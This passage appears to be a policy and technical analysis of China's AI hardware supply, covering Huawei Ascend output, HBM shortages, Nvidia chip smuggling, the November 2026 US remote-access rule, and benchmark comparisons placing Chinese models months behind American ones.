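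If the chips were 910Cs, their main components may have been made outside China. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. LongCat-2.0 therefore shows that a Chinese company can train a large model without Nvidia's chips, though it may still need components from foreign factories.

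LongCat-2.0 is good but not at the frontier. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that it beat GPT-5.5 on a demanding programming test, but Cunningham says it scores closer to Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on outside benchmarks.

Some announcements about Chinese chips concern only post-training. In June 2026, a team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), the team updated all the parameters instead of a small added set. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes about 26 terabytes of memory, so the model had to be spread over at least 200 chips. Full-parameter post-training is a harder test of the chips than inference,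 but it is a far shorter and smaller job than pretraining.

### DeepSeek's failed run and its plans for V5

DeepSeek has had less success than Meituan. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia. The attempt came before the 950, and Huawei's software has improved since. The failure still matters because DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at programming chips and had Huawei's help.

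DeepSeek's next model, V4, may have been trained partly on Ascends. Cunningham cites a Reuters report of this, but neither Reuters nor Huawei specified the stage of training. Reinforcement learning would suit Ascends better than pretraining does, because it consists mostly of generating answers.

In November 2026, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited several industry sources as saying that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). The plan fits an earlier report in The Information, *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that year he expected Huawei to start delivering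 training chips as early as the fourth quarter.

Whether V5 is practical on Ascends depends on how many DeepSeek gets. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pretrain a model like Kimi K3, with about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, in 49 days. The estimate ranges from 33 to 146 days because nobody knows how reliable such a cluster would be. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. In a leaked meeting transcript, Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. If these were all 950DTs, the run would take about five months at Cunningham's central rate, and DeepSeek would have none left for experiments or for serving users.

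### Making chips without EUV machines

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print very fine lines. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines and prints each fine layer in several passes. The extra passes take time and create more chances for error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

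Errors also reduce the yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is approximately

e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. The same defect rate would give a yield of only 18% for the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for the 950's dies of about 400. Since a wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, it would produce about 3.3 times as many good ones.

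This probably explains why the 950 is slower than the 910C. Each 950 does about 64% as much arithmetic, but Huawei would get roughly twice as much from each wafer. McGuire likewise takes the drop in speed as a sign that most earlier Ascends came from TSMC and that Chinese factories struggled to make the same design. Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of the new parts meet the full specification, so Huawei sells the 950 in many versions, pairing weaker processors with weaker memory.

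Forecasters disagree about whether SMIC's factories are still the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Huawei by the end of 2025 and to reach 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports a more cautious JP Morgan estimate of 800,000 to 850,000 large Huawei dies in 2026, enough for about 400,000 chips with two dies each.

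### The memory shortage

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree that HBM is now the main bottleneck. HBM is hard to make because manufacturers have to stack and connect many thin memory dies, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. Before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. A 910C needs eight of them, so the stockpile could supply at most 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

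Chinese memory makers can't yet fill the gap. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts CXMT, the largest of them, three to four years behind the global leaders. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as 25 November 2026. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer.

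Shan and Patel list the memory in Huawei's 950PR chip as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the cheaper type found in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the processor to be ordinary HBM, and the 950PR's memory is only half as fast as the 910C's. Using slower memory lets Huawei build far more chips, though they are poorly suited to training.

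### How much can Huawei produce in 2026?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, based on the memory available for each type. This total comprises 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 950DTs, a quarter of them with smuggled HBM. Counting a 910C as 0.79 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.505 gives

(430,000 × 0.79) + (1,070,000 × 0.505) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents.

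For his December 2025 forecasts, McGuire took the highest public estimates of Huawei's production, assumed it would grow and split the 2026 total equally between 910Cs and 950s. He doubled the numbers for an aggressive scenario. The table converts his forecasts using Epoch AI's ratios. It also includes a SemiAnalysis forecast, which counts only 910Cs with Chinese HBM, according to an online summary of *Huawei Ascend production ramp* (2025).

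| Estimate for 2026 | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| *Huawei Ascend production ramp*, Chinese HBM only | 0.25–0.3 | 0.20–0.24 |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| McGuire, aggressive scenario | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Most of the disagreement is about memory. Epoch AI counted foreign HBM, which SemiAnalysis left out. Epoch AI also had evidence from 2026 that Huawei was building hundreds of thousands of 950PRs with slower memory. Without the 950PRs, its total would fall to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a better measure of the chips suited to training. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM could also be too high if Downing is right that volume production had not begun by late November.

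Shipment data are consistent with the figures in the middle of the table. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites the market researcher IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026. At that pace, full-year shipments would reach 1.14 million.

All these estimates are far below Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI puts at 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's share would be below 4%. Huawei's output is still large enough for some very big training runs. At Cunningham's central rate, the year's 320,000 950DTs could together complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month. But no single developer will get all of them, and many will go to inference.

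### Do the controls help or hurt Huawei?

The export controls have given Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. According to IDC, Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, after Huawei's shipments rose 86% in a year. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) predicts that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon will dominate. Developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips also find faults in their software, CANN, which Huawei can then fix. Nvidia's software improved in the same way, and Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive.

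McGuire concludes the opposite, that Huawei's weakness is "evidence that the controls are working". He calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Peddie reports that Huawei has admitted it can't keep up with demand.

Each account is right about different controls. Restrictions on selling Nvidia's chips to China increase demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while restrictions on EUV machines and HBM limit how many Huawei can make. Huawei can have a high market share during a severe shortage because the market shrinks when Nvidia can't supply it. The Chinese government also protects Huawei by limiting H200 imports, so not all of Huawei's growth is due to the American rules.

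Protection does little to increase supply until Chinese companies can make more HBM. Epoch AI expects that Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, hardly more than its total for 2026. Smuggled HBM or more chips with slower memory would raise that figure. But even with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

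## How much controlled hardware do Chinese developers reach anyway?

Huawei can't make enough chips for the Chinese market, and restricted Nvidia chips fill part of the gap. Smugglers bring some into China, and Chinese companies remotely rent others in foreign datacentres. Smuggling has been illegal since the first chip controls in October 2022, but most renting was legal until a new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

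### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates depend heavily on method. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times, working from sales contracts and company filings, reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025. At about $450,000 for a server with eight chips, $1 billion would buy roughly 18,000 chips.

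Prosecutions give a minimum for the scale of smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips from one network, or half of CNAS's lower bound for a whole year, so that bound is probably too low. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, over about $2.5 billion of servers. They alleged that a South-East Asian company bought the servers and that many went on to China. These are accusations, and court cases cover only the schemes that investigators have found.

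The largest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

Converting this figure from gigawatts to a number of chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses. xAI's Colossus 1 datacentre uses almost 1,500 watts per accelerator, including servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run a million H100s. The total in H100 equivalents is higher if the chips are newer, or if the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips themselves. The table assumes that a B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s and that its supporting equipment uses 800 watts, the same as for an H100.

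| Assumption | Watts per chip | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s, whole datacentre | 1,500 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All B300s, whole datacentre | 2,200 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| All H100s, chips alone | 700 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| All B300s, chips alone | 1,400 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Even the lowest result is more than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But smugglers probably needed several years to bring in that many chips, so comparing their total with one year of Huawei's production overstates how much smuggling supplies relative to Huawei.

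### What the trade statistics show

SemiAnalysis bases part of its case on public customs data. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore suggests that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries.

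The customs code doesn't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, which are mostly not subject to the chip controls, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. For Indonesia and Malaysia, the trade averages $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, about the price of a server with eight top AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026.

The average price of $400,000 per unit is fairly good evidence that most of the money is going on AI hardware. If ordinary servers cost $10,000 and AI servers $450,000, AI servers would have to make up 89% of the units to produce that average. If the AI machines were complete racks costing $3.5 million each, they would make up only 11% of the units but still about 98% of the value.

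Smuggled chips can't be distinguished from legal ones by price, because an H200 server is also expensive and some of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in 2026 could appear in the same statistics. The 75-fold gap is also less dramatic than it sounds. Taiwan sends few servers directly to China, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. Nanos and colleagues overstate the reliability of the public data when they call it "infallible".

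They estimate that these statistics show about $11 billion or more in suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, which would use between a fifth and a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years or from routes that these figures miss. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

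SemiAnalysis also compares the number of GPUs leaving factories with the number in datacentres outside China, and it consistently finds a surplus. Some of that surplus could be in warehouses, in transit or in undisclosed datacentres. The firm sells its detailed supply data to subscribers, so it benefits from attention to the subject, and outsiders can't easily check its private sources. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is strong, but it is much weaker for the specific figure of 1.5 gigawatts.

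Nvidia has denied that the export controls contain a loophole and says it strictly follows the rules, according to 中财网's *白宫指责Moonshot违规用英伟达黑井芯片造Kimi* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The company argued in 2025 that building datacentres from smuggled chips makes little sense, because Nvidia supports only authorised products. Lack of support makes a large training cluster harder to run, but it evidently hasn't deterred buyers. Nvidia could also be following every rule while its customers' customers resell the chips.

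### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents chips in a foreign datacentre sends its code and data there, trains a model and downloads the result, without ever taking possession of the chips. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power in this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A datacentre could therefore legally let a Chinese customer use chips that nobody could ship to it without a licence.

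iFlytek, which has been on the US Entity List since 2019, rented access to Nvidia A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian datacentres, and that such training had increased since the United States stopped H20 sales that April. This was legal because foreign companies owned the datacentres. DeepSeek, by contrast, had stockpiled Nvidia chips and trained its models in China.

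The clusters Chinese developers use abroad can be very large. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company. Each B200 is around 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about five weeks. Clusters of this size help explain why the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance".

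The licence requirement does restrict owning chips abroad, because it has covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025. When BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether the requirement for subsidiaries still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

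### Which chips trained Kimi K3?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. About a week later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reports that the US government was investigating both matters.

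Headline writers turned this into a claim that Moonshot had used banned chips for K3. Kratsios was more careful about the hardware, writing "likely" and referring to Moonshot's models in general. His statement also combined acts with different legal consequences. Supplying GB300 servers to Moonshot required a licence anywhere in the world, but renting GB300s from a Thai datacentre generally didn't at that time.

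The public evidence is thin. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time to use those outputs. Others pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to Stan's request for comment.

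In November Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

Even if the documents are genuine, those servers are unlikely to explain how K3 was trained. A B300 server normally holds eight chips, so 32 servers would hold 256, with the combined speed of about 640 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take 15 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the lower estimate of K3's pretraining compute. They would be more useful for experiments, post-training or serving customers.

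The Thai chips could explain much more. About 2,000 GB300s, or 28 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, could perform 10^25 FLOP in two months. But the published accounts of Kratsios's statement don't give the number of chips, so it is impossible to tell whether Moonshot had enough to train K3 or only enough for tests.

### The November 2026 rule

The US government then moved to restrict renting. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a datacentre that provides significant computing power to a Chinese company. The rule applies to datacentres in any country and to customers whose ultimate parent company is Chinese. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS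 will consider licence applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million units of combined TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. For H100s, that allows

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run and more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese start-up can therefore still rent enough chips for research, but nobody can train a frontier model in a reasonable time while staying below the threshold.

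The limit for B300s is only about 215 chips, which train roughly as fast as 540 H100s. The rule is stricter for newer chips because the B300's TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which training mostly doesn't use. The 32 servers in the disputed Moonshot documents would be slightly over the limit.

Linked datacentres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster among connected sites. A customer might rent smaller amounts of computing power from unrelated companies and combine them with a method like DiLoCo, but BIS could argue that the sites were linked if they worked as one system.

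The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A foreign datacentre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Datacentres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. Its limits may be hard to enforce, since the same GPUs can also train language models.

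To curb smuggling, the rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips be diverted. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. BIS also warned that it could impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

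Singapore was already under scrutiny because of Megaspeed, a company there that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive resigned days before the rule came out, over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. That probably added to the pressure for a rule, but officials were already drafting one, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

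### Early effects and legal doubts

Companies reacted before BIS had time to decide many licence applications. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some datacentre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. These reactions all came within about two weeks, so they could reflect uncertainty about the new licences more than a lasting loss of supply.

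The rule's legal basis is less secure than its early effects might suggest. For years BIS held that supplying computing power was not an export. In the new rule, BIS tries to avoid contradicting this by regulating the chips and what datacentres use them for, instead of the sale of computing time. That argument is strongest for chips that haven't been shipped yet, and weaker for a datacentre that bought its chips legally and has served the same Chinese customers ever since. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about such past arrangements "contestable".

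The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit power over foreign access to controlled chips through cloud services. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a gap that many people see in BIS's existing powers, and a datacentre company could argue in court that Congress wouldn't need the bill if BIS already had the power. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, but it also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation in early December.

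Other objections concern how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. BIS also skipped the usual public consultation before the rule took effect, although it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. This is a weaker ground for a challenge, because the 2018 export control law exempts such rules from the normal consultation requirements and limits how companies can contest them in court.

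One remaining gap is that Chinese companies can legally build datacentres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The November rule appears not to restrict this, since chips that stay in the country are never exported. The Remote Access Security Act could cover it.

Renting is still easier to stop than smuggling. An American official can pressure a Malaysian datacentre that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but has little influence over whoever runs a server already in Shenzhen. If the rule holds, some demand for rented chips will probably move to smuggled ones, or to Huawei's.

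### Judging a model without knowing its chips

Kimi K3 attracted attention for coming close to the leading American models despite Moonshot's limited computing resources, as Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. That would be impressive evidence that better algorithms can make up for limited hardware, unless Moonshot had thousands of GB300s in Thailand.

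DeepSeek-V3 is much better evidence than K3 because DeepSeek reported which chips it used and for how many GPU-hours, so anyone can check those details against the size of the run. For K3, even a good estimate of the final run's compute can't show whether that run used restricted chips, or how much more compute went into failed experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Moonshot's published methods are still useful evidence of efficiency. If a controlled test shows that a new design needs 20% less compute, that result is valid even if the test ran on smuggled chips. But it does not show that a company trained a near-frontier model without the chips that the United States tried to withhold.

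Chinese companies also have reasons to be selective about what they disclose. Naming a restricted chip could prompt an investigation, while training on Chinese chips brings good publicity, as it did for Meituan. A company that doesn't name its chips may be using H800s it bought legally in 2023 or chips it rented legally before November 2026, so silence isn't proof of smuggling. But because disclosure is selective, the Chinese models with known hardware are probably not representative of the rest.

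## How far behind are Chinese models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model on 3 December 2026 had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. In the spring, US government testers had put a different Chinese model about eight months behind. Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap had largely closed, with the two countries' top models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). The three estimates used different tests and defined the gap differently.

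### Counting back from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, because it puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counts back from the day its weights became public to the release of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag is counted from that date, so its length depends on the end date chosen.

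| End of the count | What happened | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot opened the model to customers | 52 days |
| 4 November | The weights became public | 64 days |
| 3 December | Raschka made his comparison | 93 days |

For a comparison of countries, 23 October is a better end date than 4 November, because Moonshot had the model whether or not anyone else could download it. The lag also grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model appears, so measuring it on launch day gives the shortest figure. Scores rarely tie exactly, so *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) discusses matching a Chinese model to the next higher-scoring American model, the next lower-scoring one, or a trend line. Raschka's method uses the higher-scoring model, which gives a shorter lag than using the lower-scoring one.

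The other simple measure is the score difference on one date. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368, or 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. That is hard to interpret, and turning it into a percentage makes it worse. At the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3. The difference is under 6%, which sounds like near parity. But OpenAI's o3 had passed Qwen3-Max's score on 16 April, so the lag was eight and a half months. (Adding 1,000 to every score on the index would shrink the percentage to less than 1% without changing any model.)

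Points do convert to time if the frontier moves steadily. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so

(154.0 − 145.3) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7.5 months,

close to the lag from the release dates. Neither figure is precise. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, with an uncertainty range from 141.0 to 147.2, and the frontier takes more than five months to cover a range that wide.

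### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro through nine tests in five fields, which it had chosen before seeing any results. CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the formula that Ho and colleagues used to link AI tests, applied to single questions instead of whole tests. On its capability scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4-Pro completes half the time. The closest American match for V4-Pro was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

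DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, also puts the model only 2.2 months behind. CAISI's individual scores show where most of the disagreement comes from.

| Test | Questions | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 96% | 93% |
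| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 81% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 46% | 79% | Not tested |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 44% | 78% | 41% |

V4-Pro was at most 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the first three tests, but 33 or 34 points behind on the two with hidden questions. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

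The usual explanation is that developers train for public tests, either deliberately or because the questions and answers have spread across the web. Distillation could have a similar effect, if a student model picks up standard answers more easily than the judgement needed for a long, unfamiliar job. Both probably matter, but CAISI's figures don't prove it. The largest gap in the table is on CTF-Archive, which is public (though CAISI tested V4-Pro on only some of the puzzles and estimated the rest). GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile as V4-Pro, and nobody takes that as a sign that OpenAI cheated. Both models do well in science and mathematics and poorly on PortBench and the hacking puzzles.

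I think at least some of the difference comes from difficulty. When every model scores over 90% on a mathematics test, their scores can't differ by much. Writing a whole program or breaking into one takes many correct steps in a row, so a moderately weaker model fails far more often. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job about 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it about 22% of the time.

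CAISI's next major test had a similar result. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, by the Chinese developer Zhipu, about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 came within two percentage points of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on GPQA-Diamond but scored 42% on PortBench, where Mythos Preview scored 80%. Small differences on the public tests also depend on how the tests are set up. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu had written, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

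### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro against their American rivals

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On the 35 tests the company published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3's cost at $0.94 per task, a little less than Sol's and about half that of Opus 4.8. Raschka calculates a lag of 95 days for K3.

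A week later, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published much less favorable results from two hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and tries to build an attack from it. K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the top American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the other test, a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the top American models completed 28.5.

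The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which is the right choice for comparing ability but produces higher scores than an ordinary customer could get. But hacking is only one skill, and the blog post *On Kimi K3* reports that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's general index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

K3.1 Pro followed in October. Moonshot kept K3's base and added much more reinforcement learning, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot also deliberately reduced the model's hacking skills. This lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above K3's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

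Outside testers confirmed that K3.1 Pro had improved greatly. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so K3.1 Pro was four to five months behind.

Reports conflict on how K3.1 Pro ranks on general tests. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it overtook GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1 Flash, on the Intelligence Index. On Epoch AI's index, however, GPT-6 Astra shared first place that same week, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

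K3.1 Pro did worse on a programming test from the data company Surge AI, made up of 60 tasks that require the judgement of a very senior engineer. It scored 16.7%, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, even though it matched Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. A low score on one difficult test can reflect a developer's priorities as much as its country's position.

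Qwen4-Max is the hardest leading Chinese model to place. Alibaba launched it in mid-November without releasing the weights and claimed it rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Raschka's comparison covers only open-weight models, so it omits Qwen4-Max. An earlier Alibaba model, Qwen 3.8 Max, tied with K3.1 Pro on Surge AI's test.

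### Measuring by the length of a task

METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is easier to interpret than points on an index, and it has no maximum score for models to cluster near.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so a closed model could handle tasks

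2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times

as long as an open model from the same date. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would correspond to roughly 7 hours for an open model.

Mozilla also found that open models' horizons doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Two fitted lines are weak evidence for that forecast, especially since a late starter can improve quickly just by copying methods that already work.

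### The lag since 2023

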